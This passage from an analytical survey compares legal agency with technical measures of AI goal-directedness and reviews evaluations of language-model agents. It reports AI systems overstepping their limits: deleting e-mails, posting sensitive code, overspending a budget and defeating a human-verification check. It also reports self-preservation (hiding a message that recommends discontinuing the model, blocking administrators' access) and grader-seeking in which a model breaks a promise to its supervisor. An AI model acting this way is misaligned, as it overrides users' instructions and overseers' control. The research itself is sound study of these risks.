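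Wilson and colleagues propose to build such systems with active inference, a theory from neurobiology. The program keeps one set of probabilities for the state of the world and another for the observations it prefers, and uses both to choose actions. An engineer can read the two sets and trace how they led to an action. This fits the belief-desire account well, but mostly because the designers built in the two sets and labelled them. The approach is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody has labelled its internal parts this way.

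List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes on the harder case. List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target or a ranking of possible outcomes. A state of this kind controls an action if two things are true:

- without the state, the system would not have performed the action;
- with the state, it would also have performed the action in other, similar circumstances.

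A committee member's intention to vote yes meets both conditions for causing the arm to rise, but the exact pattern of firing in the member's brain does not, because a slightly different pattern would also have raised the arm.

Critics reply that language models have no stable beliefs, since they may answer the same question differently when the wording changes. List answers that accurate internal representations can help a model predict text, so training may produce them as a by-product. He cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark that found individual units in language models encoding places and dates. The study is evidence that models represent such information, but it does not yet show that these representations control what the models do. To show that a model meets List's own conditions, a researcher would have to alter the unit for, say, the location of Toronto and check that the model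 then plans a different route.

Belief-desire accounts have the odd consequence that the most faithful legal agents would be among the least autonomous. Wilson and colleagues say that an action on someone else's behalf is not fully autonomous, because it conforms to the other person's mental states. A legal agent's job is to act on someone else's behalf.

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

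Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without choosing a frame of reference. They split Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four and argue that each depends on such a choice.

1. *Boundary.* A person feeling their way with a stick might include the stick or not. A learning program might include its whole neural network, or only the last few layers, with the rest counting as its environment. The best policy can differ between the two.
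2. *Source of action.* The causal method can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another. Kenton and colleagues admit this, using the example of a blueprint for a thermometer. If the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint is the decision. If someone leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision.
3. *Goal.* Any behaviour fits some goal, so an observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
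4. *Adaptation.* A program that always turns left at a red light and right at a green one changes its output with its input. It also follows one rule that never changes. An observer has to decide which kind of change counts.

A system with a given boundary has agency if it meets the other three conditions. Since each condition depends on a choice, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency does too. They present this as a philosophical argument and have not yet defined a frame mathematically or proved the claim.

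*Defining Agency* already contained the best reply, an argument against the premise about boundaries. If a system is an individual only because an observer draws a line around it, then the observer must also be an individual, which would require a second observer, then a third, and so on without end. Some systems must therefore draw their own boundaries. For example, a bacterium's membrane and the reactions inside it sustain each other, so a biologist who left out the membrane would be making a mistake rather than choosing another frame.

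This is convincing for bacteria but doesn't help much with software. Software has no self-maintaining network to discover, so an engineer still has to decide whether "the system" includes the training procedure. Barandiaran and colleagues also concede that modellers often have some choice about what counts as a system adjusting its exchange with its surroundings, so part of the problem remains even for organisms.

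Dennett's intentional stance makes successful prediction the test of whether something has beliefs and desires. List instead treats a good explanation as evidence of agency, much as the success of theories of gravity is evidence that gravity exists. If List is right, two observers could use different frames and one of them could be wrong. Abel and colleagues come close to allowing this when they suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. If there is a good reason to prefer one frame, the choice isn't arbitrary, although agency may still depend on the frame.

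### One controller, several verdicts

Suppose an office has a controller that reads the temperature every ten minutes and either sends a signal to a heater or doesn't. Its supplier chose a target of 20° and retrains the controller every Sunday on the week's records. One Monday in January, an electrician replaces the heater with an air conditioner that starts on the same signal. The controller keeps cooling a cold office until Sunday. After retraining, it sends the signal only when the office is too warm.

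The supplier sells two versions. One looks up its response to each temperature in a list. The other stores the latest reading, the target and a prediction of what the signal will do, and picks whichever action should bring the office closer to 20°. The two versions behave identically all week, so MEG would give them the same score.

| Definition | List only, between Sundays | List together with its retraining | Stored target and prediction, between Sundays |
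|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (Kenton and colleagues) | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Minimal agency (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Belief-desire | No | Arguably | Yes, in a thin sense |

In the middle column, the controller passes the causal test because its rule changes when the signal's effect changes. It fails the conditions for minimal agency because the supplier chose the target and nothing happens to the controller if the staff are cold. The retraining procedure uses a target and a record of what the signal did, and these cause the new list, so a generous belief-desire theorist might accept it as an agent.

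The case in the last column is the most awkward. On a belief-desire account, the controller wants 20° and has a false belief about the air conditioner. A person who hadn't heard about the electrician would make the same mistake and would still be an agent. The person passes the causal test because they would stop once someone told them about the electrician. If an engineer corrected the controller's stored prediction, its choices would also change at once, but it isn't clear whether the engineer would be informing the controller or rebuilding it.

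Abel and colleagues' account explains why the answers differ between the first two columns, where adding the retraining moves the boundary, but not why they differ within the last column, where the boundary stays the same and the definitions have different requirements. A court therefore has no single technical definition of an agent to compare with the legal one. An expert witness who testified that the controller "is an agent in the technical sense" would be right under one published definition and wrong under another, so the first question in cross-examination should be which definition the witness used.

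## Measuring goal-directedness in language models

After choosing a definition of goal-directedness, an expert witness has to apply it to the software in dispute, which is now often built on a language model. Suppose an employer asks an AI agent for the five best applicants out of 200, and it opens 30 files and returns five mediocre applicants. The employer can't tell from the five names alone whether the agent loses track of long lists and couldn't have done better, or could have judged all 200 files well but stopped early.

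Ability is therefore a *confounder*, a factor that can produce the same results as the one under study. MEG doesn't separate ability from goal-directedness, and the Functional Intentionality Test has a similar problem. Lassiter and Bent report that a system scores only 1 out of 4 for purpose if it can restate its goal but is easily redirected. A model might be easily redirected just because it has a poor memory.

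### Comparing a model with its own abilities

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance predicted from the model's abilities − random performance)

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow and 0 if it does no better than chance. The difficult part is the prediction. In the simplest task, a model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings are typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. The researchers predict its performance in four steps:

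1. They give the model a separate task, finding the height of a single block, and record its errors.
2. They add errors drawn from that record to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task.
3. They pick the two blocks that now look tallest and add up their true heights.
4. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

Suppose the blocks are 6, 7, 9 and 10 cm tall, so a tower of two chosen at random averages 16 cm. The other numbers in this table are also invented.

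| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average height predicted from its measuring ability | 18.5 cm | 17.5 cm |
| Average height it actually builds | 17.5 cm | 17.5 cm |
| Goal-directedness | 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6 | 1.5 / 1.5 = 1 |

The towers are equally tall, but Model A could have done better and Model B could not.

In a second task, the model divides the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, so it must think of the possible arrangements, work out their heights and choose the best. In a third task, it must also build the towers, while the environment replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupts it with passages from Wikipedia. The fourth task adds the noisy measurements.

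The experiments, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it took only one per block and built a poor pair of towers. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but lost that advantage when it also had to choose the arrangement.

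Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly taller towers when the researchers urged it to "really go for it", and shorter ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of its predicted performance. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, so the length of the conversation was not the main explanation for the shortfall either.

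The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that was as careless with a single block as with the full task would lower its own predicted performance and could still score 1. The test also covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score may mean that the model is pursuing a different goal. For example, developers often train models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity instead of height.

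These models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models kept inventing the environment's replies. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current products, but the method could still be useful for tasks that divide neatly into parts.

An earlier proposal, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, assesses goal-directedness without measuring abilities. It compares how likely a policy is to come from choosing a reward and optimising for it with how likely it is to come from choosing a policy at random. A variant favours sparse rewards, which a system earns in only a few situations and so has to plan for. Xu and Rivera tested the idea on small decision problems, then on Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies of the model on feedback about one word fragment in each text and others on feedback about every fragment. A classifier could largely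 distinguish the two groups by their internal activity. This result is evidence about how a model was trained, and only indirectly about whether it pursues goals.

### GPT-OSS-20B in a maze

A model can also fail because it misunderstands its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model's moves both with the best possible moves and with what the model seemed to believe. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, is a fairly small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and it had to cross a grid to a goal square one step at a time.

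The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and six wall densities, from open to a maze with no loops. For each combination, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each, for 3,000 runs in total. They let it see the whole grid because models did badly when parts were hidden. Even the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking walked towards dead ends it had already seen, and the researchers could not easily tell whether such failures came from a lack of ability or the lack of a goal.

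When the model could see the whole grid, the share of its moves on a shortest route fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in the densest mazes. The researchers also rotated grids by 90 degrees, reflected them, swapped rows with columns, and exchanged the start and the goal, but none of these changes made a statistically significant difference. The model was evidently not relying on a habit such as going right, which the software trained on *CoinRun* had learned.

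Keys affected the model more. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its moves that were not on a shortest route, 75% went towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often there than in the same grid without a key (71% against 76%), but with about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

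The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That would explain the detours without assuming that the model has a lasting desire for keys. A test that measured only whether the model reached the goal would have missed the detours, since it still did so in 99% of the runs with the useless key and no door.

### What the probes recovered

To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activity. The better probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but it was much worse at finding walls. The probe's accuracy dropped from 75% to 60% once the model had finished reasoning, perhaps because the model's internal activity then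 held less information about the layout and more about the next move.

Another probe was used to predict the next ten moves from the model's activity. After the model had reasoned, the probe got the first move right 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It got five moves in a row right only 7% of the time, and did better on this measure with activity recorded before the reasoning. Guessing would get five in a row about once in a thousand tries, but this is a weak comparison because moves along a corridor tend to repeat. The model seems to have had a rough plan for several moves and a clearer idea of the first.

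The researchers then checked the model's mistakes against the map that the first probe recovered. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. They concluded that many failures came from the model's imprecise representation of the grid rather than from a weak goal.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is not strong. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so even a very inaccurate map would make some wrong moves look right by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the recovered map did (87% against 83%). The recovered map did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but each extra position makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

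The probes also don't show that the model used the information they detected. The researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once and at particular points in the text. Replacing activity in a single layer at the points where the probes had worked didn't change the moves.

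### Stronger models and longer tasks

Models have improved greatly since these experiments, but the problem of ability remains because the tasks have become harder too. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (October 2026) gives models 77 long tasks to carry out by typing commands into a computer. The best of the 15 models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 37 tasks. Its 40 failures could come from weak skills, losing sight of the goal, or both, and the pass rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

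Other research examines whether models' goals stay stable over time. In an earlier stock-trading simulation, several models drifted from their assigned goal, apparently because they copied patterns in the preceding text. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) extends this work to newer models. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates consistent errors from errors that vary between attempts, and finds that the varying errors make up a larger share as models take more steps. A system with a stable unintended goal should instead err in a consistent direction. But the method only works for tasks with a correct answer, which open-ended instructions such as "grow the business" lack.

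Ability matters less if researchers compare a model with itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model was doing what its developers wanted or what it believed its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers in training, would reward. The two goals usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a piece of work.

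| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both copies have roughly the same skills, so lack of ability can't explain the gap between 87% and 9%. The late version was evidently following the grader. But it was an experimental version without safety training, so these are not figures for the o3 that OpenAI released.

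Teaching the beliefs through training also avoids a problem that Ward and colleagues had with GPT-4, whose behaviour changed for unrelated reasons when the prompt described an outcome. For example, a model might identify a preference stated in its prompt as a test.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, made similar comparisons without retraining the models. They put 23 models into 11 simulated situations where the model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing it. They varied 12 features of each situation independently and collected over 600,000 responses. Six features were strategic, including whether the model was under threat and whether the disapproved act would work. The other six included irrelevant filler text and instructions about acting independently.

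The strategic and non-strategic features explained the behaviour about equally well. If the models had been calculating how to protect a goal, the strategic features should have mattered more. But more capable models reacted somewhat more strongly to a conflict between their goals and people's, although individual models differed a lot.

Removing the threat while keeping everything else the same gives much better evidence about self-preservation than the raw rate of bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no bad behaviour at first and had to adjust the situations to produce it, so the rate partly reflects their adjustments.

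### What behaviour can't settle

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that better experiments can fix behavioural measures. They accept that comparing a system with its own abilities could in theory handle some of their examples, including a stone that can't move towards cheese however much it might "want" to. Their other objections also apply to language models. In one of their examples, a model tries to block administrators' access to its server. It might be protecting itself, following a security rule too literally or trying to finish a job without interruption, and a label like "blocks access" is too coarse to distinguish these explanations.

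Uncertainty and the presence of other agents make goal-directedness harder to measure. A mouse that walks away from cheese while another mouse watches may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The same doubt arises when two companies' AI agents negotiate and one accepts a bad price. To measure that agent's abilities separately, an investigator would need to know what it believed about the other side. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching groups of agents in realistic simulations instead of scoring them one by one, though they admit that a simulation is informative only if it resembles real use.

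*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that some uncertainty would remain even if the observer knew the system's goal, the system knew exactly what its actions do in familiar surroundings, and it always chose the action it expected to work best.

In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B and tries to maximise recovery. The hospital then considers using it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. At least two internal models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen and done so far. The recovery rates follow from the paper's equations.

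| Patients and internal model | Recovery with A | Recovery with B | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The two models can differ because unobserved traits may affect both blood pressure and recovery. Patients with naturally high pressure may therefore respond differently from patients whose pressure a drug raised to the same level. The AI's internal model could rate B anywhere from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better and still fit the data.

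Watching the AI in more settings narrows this range. The range widens if the AI is pursuing its own notion of health and the observer knows only that this notion is closely related to the measured one. If the AI learns that something about the patients has changed, and nobody can say how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

Their theorem about fairness may be the most relevant to courts. Bellot and colleagues call a system fair in intention if it expects a person to do equally well whether or not that person belonged to another group. They prove that a system's behaviour can never establish that it intends to be unfair, or that it is even close to fair in this sense. An expert could still change the graduation date on a résumé and check whether hiring software gives it a lower score. A lower score would show unequal treatment, but not what the software expected to happen to the applicant.

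These are worst-case results because they allow for every internal model that fits the data, including very contrived ones. An investigator who can safely test a new situation doesn't have to predict what will happen in it, so the results matter most for situations that are too dangerous, rare or unexpected to test.

### Does looking inside help?

Bellot and colleagues trace the uncertainty to what observers don't know about a system's internal workings. Examining those workings directly could help, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. They also argue that a goal may not be entirely inside the system. For example, a mouse that reliably finds cheese may only be looking for something yellow.

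The best evidence that looking inside a model can help measure its goal-directedness comes from Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model, lists of two to four small jobs, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They then looked for signs of the next job in the model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier text to where the model is writing. Using 122 of these heads, they could describe the next job correctly over 90% of the time, three word fragments before the model began to write the code for it.

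Unlike most of the attempts by Arghal and colleagues, the interventions worked:

- The researchers copied the heads' output into a program in another language, and the model wrote code for the same job there in about 87% of cases.
- They used a larger set of 250 heads and replaced what those heads read from the list of jobs. The model switched to the substituted job about 94% of the time.
- They replaced the heads' record of which jobs were finished. The model skipped ahead as predicted 57% of the time, against 3% when they altered randomly chosen heads.

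The same state therefore performed the same task through different code, which is close to what belief-desire theorists require of an intention. It is also a better guide than Rajcic and Søgaard's failed classifier, because Sen Sharma and colleagues recorded the network's activity while it worked.

The experiment is still far from finding a hidden goal. The jobs were written in the prompt, and the heads seem to keep rereading them instead of storing them, so the results don't show what the model would do without written instructions. The readings were also less reliable outside programming. When the model had to infer a rule from examples, they named it correctly only 36% of the time on average. For ordinary chat, Sen Sharma and colleagues offer individual examples, including one from a model trained to give risky financial advice. Just before that model answered a person who was fed up with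 her husband, the reading described drastic action, but such readings did not always match the answer that followed.

Evidence from a model's internals is most convincing when a researcher already has a particular goal in mind and can change the internal state that corresponds to it to see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. It is much weaker when the researcher is searching for goals in general.

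### What a court or regulator could learn today

The possible findings depend mainly on how much access the vendor gives.

| Access | Available test | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of the product | Repeat a task with one detail changed | Whether that detail affects the result |
| Ordinary use, with a task that divides into parts | Compare the whole task with its parts | Whether the system uses its abilities for the assigned goal |
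| The model's weights | Read and alter internal states | Whether a particular state drives a particular choice |
| Permission to retrain copies | Teach two copies opposite beliefs | Whose preferences the model follows when they conflict |

Suppose a regulator suspects that a shopping agent favours retailers who pay its developer a commission. The regulator could offer the agent the same products at the same prices several hundred times, changing only which retailer pays the commission. If the agent tends to buy from whichever retailer pays, the regulator has good evidence of bias without needing a general score for goal-directedness. It would still have to read the developer's hidden instructions to find out whether the developer asked for the bias or the model acquired it in training.

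If the purchases don't follow the commission, the regulator has learned less, since the agent may not know who pays it, or may behave differently with larger sums or when it recognises a test. A court should be equally cautious about testimony that a system "has no hidden goals", because none of these methods can establish that.

Any result would also apply only to the version tested, including its instructions and tools. So before an expert runs any of these tests, a court would need to order the vendor to preserve the model, instructions and tools in use at the time of the disputed purchase.

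## Where the legal and technical criteria disagree

An expert who has tested the preserved software can tell a court how strongly it pursues a goal, but not whether anyone is a legal agent. Five systems show how far apart the two answers can be:

- *Spreadsheet filter*: an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and hides everyone over forty.
- *Résumé screener*: an employer asks a vendor for "good candidates", and the vendor's trained model scores the applicants and rejects the lower half before anyone reads their files.
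- *Shopping assistant*: software like Perplexity's Comet Assistant finds and orders products in a customer's browser.
- *Chess program*: someone left a program learning chess by playing against itself on a spare computer, and nobody looks at the games.
- *Courier agent*: an office tells an AI agent to get parcels delivered by nine for no more than $100 each, and it pays $150 whenever the cheaper courier would be late.

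In the table, the first six rows are legal criteria and the other six are technical.

| Criterion | Spreadsheet filter | Résumé screener | Shopping assistant | Chess program | Courier agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over a task that the user would otherwise do | Yes | Yes | Yes | No user | Yes |
| Discretion left by the user's instructions | None | Wide | Some | No user | Some, up to $100 |
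| Decisional weight | Full | Full | Low if the customer approves each order | None | Full |
| User's right of control over the supplier | No | Disputed | Unclear | No user | Unclear |
| Legal status of the program | Tool | Tool | Tool | Unused property | Tool |
| Supplier is the user's legal agent | No | Plausibly | Undecided | No | Undecided |
| A goal predicts it better than a simple rule | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
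| MEG score | Full, for keeping out people over forty | Full or almost zero | High, for getting the product | High, for winning | Higher for punctuality when it breaks the limit |
| Adapts if its actions have different effects | No | No | Perhaps | Yes, while it is learning | Perhaps |
| Outcome it intends | None | None shown | Getting the product | Winning | Delivery by nine |
| Beliefs and desires cause its actions | No | Doubtful | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably |
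| Maintains itself and sets its own norms | No | No | No | No | No |

The spreadsheet's vendor is not a legal agent, because the employer wrote the filter's rule. The filter also fails most of the technical criteria for goal-directedness, since one line describes everything it does, and it would keep hiding the same applicants even if the employer started interviewing everyone. It does count as goal-directed under MEG, because a filter that never makes a mistake is as far from random choice as possible.

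A chess program meets the technical criteria for goal-directedness but not the legal test for agency. It plays to win and would learn different moves if someone changed the rules, but it does nothing on anyone's behalf. If it ran up a large electricity bill, a court might ask whether its owner had been careless, but would have no reason to ask about agency.

The shopping assistant and the courier agent both seem to pursue their users' goals, but their suppliers' legal position is unsettled. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit called the Comet Assistant a tool without deciding whether Perplexity was its customers' legal agent.

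### A clear case of each combination

Some of the five systems are too uncertain to serve as clear examples, so this table uses three simpler cases alongside the chess program.

| | Goal-directed software | Software with no goal |
|---|---|---|
| A company is a legal agent | A literary agency's AI agent pitches an author's book | A recruiter's software chooses applicants by tossing a coin |
| Nobody is a legal agent | The chess program | A database lists candidates without scoring or filtering them |

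The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* describes a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to represent first-time authors. An author tells the software to pitch aggressively to hundreds of publishers. The author's legal agent is LitAI, not the software. The software could not be LitAI's subagent either, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's.

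If the recruiter has agreed to screen applicants for an employer and follow the employer's instructions, it is a legal agent even when its software tosses a fair coin for each applicant. The coin scores zero on MEG for every possible outcome. The database makes no decisions that MEG could score, and Chang puts its vendor at the bottom of the scale of decisional weight.

### One screener, two scores

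The résumé screener's MEG score depends on which outcome an investigator measures. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 500 of them would do the job well. The model gives a high score to 300 of those 500 and to 200 of the others, so its scores are right 60% of the time. The screener advances every high scorer and rejects everyone else.

With two options and equal stakes, MEG is 1 − H(p), where p is the chance of picking the better option and H(p) is its entropy in bits. If the outcome of interest is that high scorers advance, the screener is right every time. H(1) is 0, so it scores 1 bit per applicant. If the outcome of interest is that people who will do the job well advance and the others don't, it is right 60% of the time:

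H(0.6) = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971

MEG = 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits

At that rate, about 344 applicants would provide as much evidence of a goal as ten applicants at 1 bit each.

The full bit is easy to get, because "high scorers advance" nearly restates what the program does. The 0.03-bit figure assumes that the screener has information about how each applicant would turn out, but it has only the scores, and MacDermott and colleagues' definition limits the goal-based prediction to information available to the decision. Someone who had only the scores and wanted good workers could do no better than advance the high scorers, because 60% of them will do well, compared with 40% of the low scorers. On that model, the goal of finding good workers predicts every decision, and the measure returns to 1 bit.

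| Outcome measured | What the program can supposedly see | MEG per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers advance | Scores | 1 bit |
| Good workers advance | How each applicant will turn out | 0.03 bits |
| Good workers advance | Scores | 1 bit |

The low figure therefore reflects poor information and says little about whether the screener is "trying" to find good workers.

The vendor is legally an agent in every row, because the employer has handed the choice to it and 500 people are rejected before anyone reads their files. It would still be an agent if the scores were right only half the time. Accuracy could matter later in the case, because an employer whose screening has unequal effects may have to show that the screening is related to the job.

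### Why the verdicts differ

Legal agency is a relationship, so facts outside the program can create or end it. An expert could not determine by testing a hiring screener whether a vendor runs it under contract or the employer downloaded the model and runs it alone.

Courts also judge companies, which may supply several programs, whereas researchers judge the programs themselves. Mukherjee and Chang draw Workday and its screening software as separate points on a graph and treat the link between them as the critical one. Chang reports that when Judge Lin extended the age-discrimination group in July 2025, she defined it by a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". Workday argued that the newer features used materially different scoring algorithms, but she left that argument for a later stage. One finding about Workday could therefore cover programs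 with very different MEG scores.

A language model's behavior may also depend on training by one company, hidden instructions from another and a prompt from its user. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) suggests that the law should look at the outcomes of people and AI working together instead of separating their contributions. That would spare courts a difficult inquiry, but a court dividing damages between a vendor and an employer would still need some account of what each had done.

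A company either is a legal agent or isn't, but most technical measures are matters of degree. Lassiter and Bent use "agenticness" for the degree to which a system has the characteristics of an agent. It would be hard to choose a cut-off that turns a MEG score into a verdict. According to Chang, Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period the lawsuit covers. At 0.029 bits per application, a screener would accumulate about 32 million bits, even though each decision was only slightly better than a coin toss. A cut-off for the total would catch almost any busy program, while a cut-off for each decision could miss a small bias that affected millions of people. The difference isn't absolute, since the technical causal test gives a yes or a no and the legal criterion of decisional weight is a matter of degree.

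The two fields also use different baselines. Judge Lin's test compares software's role with the work that employers used to do themselves, while MEG compares behavior with random choice, so the recruiter's coin toss can satisfy the first and score zero on the second. The human baseline usefully groups software companies with businesses that courts already know, such as staffing agencies and recruiters, which Chang notes have faced liability as agents for decades.

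The legal and technical criteria disagree most awkwardly about control. A legal agent must act subject to a principal's control, but neither MEG nor the causal test includes this criterion. Suppose a vendor gives its customer the right to stop the screener at any time, and the customer never exercises that right. The customer has gained some control, but the screener rejects the same people and gets the same MEG score.

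Less formal definitions do mention control, but they treat its absence as a sign of agency. Lassiter and Bent describe autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties of a technical AI agent: independent planning, goal-directed behaviour, and operation without step-by-step human control.

Agency law also requires some independence. Kolt quotes a Restatement comment that control will be incomplete because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". Legal agency therefore lies between two extremes, since something with no independence is a tool and a company that nobody has the right to instruct is not a legal agent. On the technical scales, by contrast, more independence generally means more agency.

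*Acting with AI* describes a user who tells an AI agent to "arrange a speaking slot" and leaves it to choose the contacts, the negotiating position and the terms. The user resembles someone who hires an independent contractor, and clients generally aren't liable for a contractor's wrongs. But software, unlike a human contractor, can't be sued. If courts followed the analogy fully, users would escape liability as their software became more capable and needed fewer instructions, and an injured person would have to find a company to sue instead.

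### Going beyond instructions

The disagreement is clearest when a system exceeds its authority, because it can do so by pursuing its goal more consistently. Suppose the courier agent handles ten parcels and can choose between two couriers for each, only one of which will arrive by nine. The punctual courier costs no more than $100 for six of the parcels and $150 for the other four. An agent that obeyed its $100 limit would let those four arrive late.

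| | Obedient agent | Courier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels that arrive by nine | 6 | 10 |
| Parcels sent within the limit | 10 | 6 |
| MEG for arriving by nine | 0.03 bits | 1 bit |
| MEG for arriving by nine only if the limit allows | 1 bit | 0.03 bits |

The MEG scores are per parcel and assume equal stakes. The agent that breaks the limit looks far more goal-directed when measured against punctuality alone, but the result reverses when the investigator includes the limit in the goal. Under the rule that Riedl and Desai describe, a human assistant with the same instructions would owe the office $50 for each of the four expensive deliveries, or $200 in total.

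An investigator can easily add a $100 limit to a utility function, but implied authority is harder to include because it can change with the contents of the parcel or a remark in yesterday's e-mail. Courts can also recognise authority that nobody gave, such as the "agency of necessity" that Blycha and colleagues mention. It arises only in narrow circumstances. For example, a carrier who can't reach the owner of a load of fruit might have authority to sell it before it rots.

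Authority also differs from technical access. Blycha and colleagues describe a bank's AI agent and a corporate customer's AI agent that settle a payment between them. Each agent's digital keys determine which systems it can reach, but the limits on what it may agree to are in paper contracts and separate systems that neither agent can read.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Restatement's definition of agency and measures overreach directly. In its opening example, a woman asks an AI agent to suggest which e-mails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list but has already deleted several of the e-mails. They were only promotions, so she has lost nothing important, but the agent did more than she asked.

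The benchmark turns 44 real cases of this kind into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions would exceed the instruction. The software can always take the forbidden action, but it can also finish every task without doing so. In one task, a programmer lets an AI agent consult a forum about an error but not post there. The agent posts a reply containing sensitive code and then reports the correct fix, so it completes the task but exceeds its authority.

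Zhang and colleagues ran four models in 24 configurations, for 6,864 runs. The AI agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. They did so about as often when the forbidden action would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%), so testing only for harm would miss many cases. Telling the models to reason longer made almost no difference. Some of the overreach occurred in runs where the agent failed to finish the task, so excessive focus on completing the task does not fully explain it.

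The 19.2% is not a rate of legal violations, because Zhang and colleagues took the forbidden actions from cases in which someone had regarded the act as out of bounds and did not ask what a reasonable legal agent would have believed. AI agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority less often (14.0% against 21.6%), but this may be partly because the simulated user refused every forbidden action that an agent proposed.

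Real users complain about similar behaviour. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 498 cases of AI agents acting outside a task's intended scope, 276 of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking, and only 81 of agents asking for permission unnecessarily. These figures come from reported failures, so they don't show how often agents overreach in ordinary use.

Users cannot always authorise what their software does. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that platforms should not arbitrarily exclude software that a customer has authorised to use the customer's own account. The software would lose this protection if it bypassed a security system or continued after the customer revoked permission. Suppose a shop asks the shopping assistant to prove that it is human. An assistant that defeats the check pursues the batteries more persistently than one that stops and tells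 the customer, but it would lose the protection.

When a human employee oversteps, courts may ask whose purpose the employee was serving, which is partly a question about goals. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that this inquiry suits software poorly because AI agents hardly ever pursue interests of their own, and it proposes holding the provider responsible for every deviation. That rule is simple and would help victims, but it ignores the distinction courts draw between employees who overstep for their employer and those who overstep for themselves. The courier agent overspent to get the office's parcels delivered. If it had instead used the office's card to rent computing power for itself, a court applying the human test might well find that it had stopped working for the office.

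### A shared word or a shared problem?

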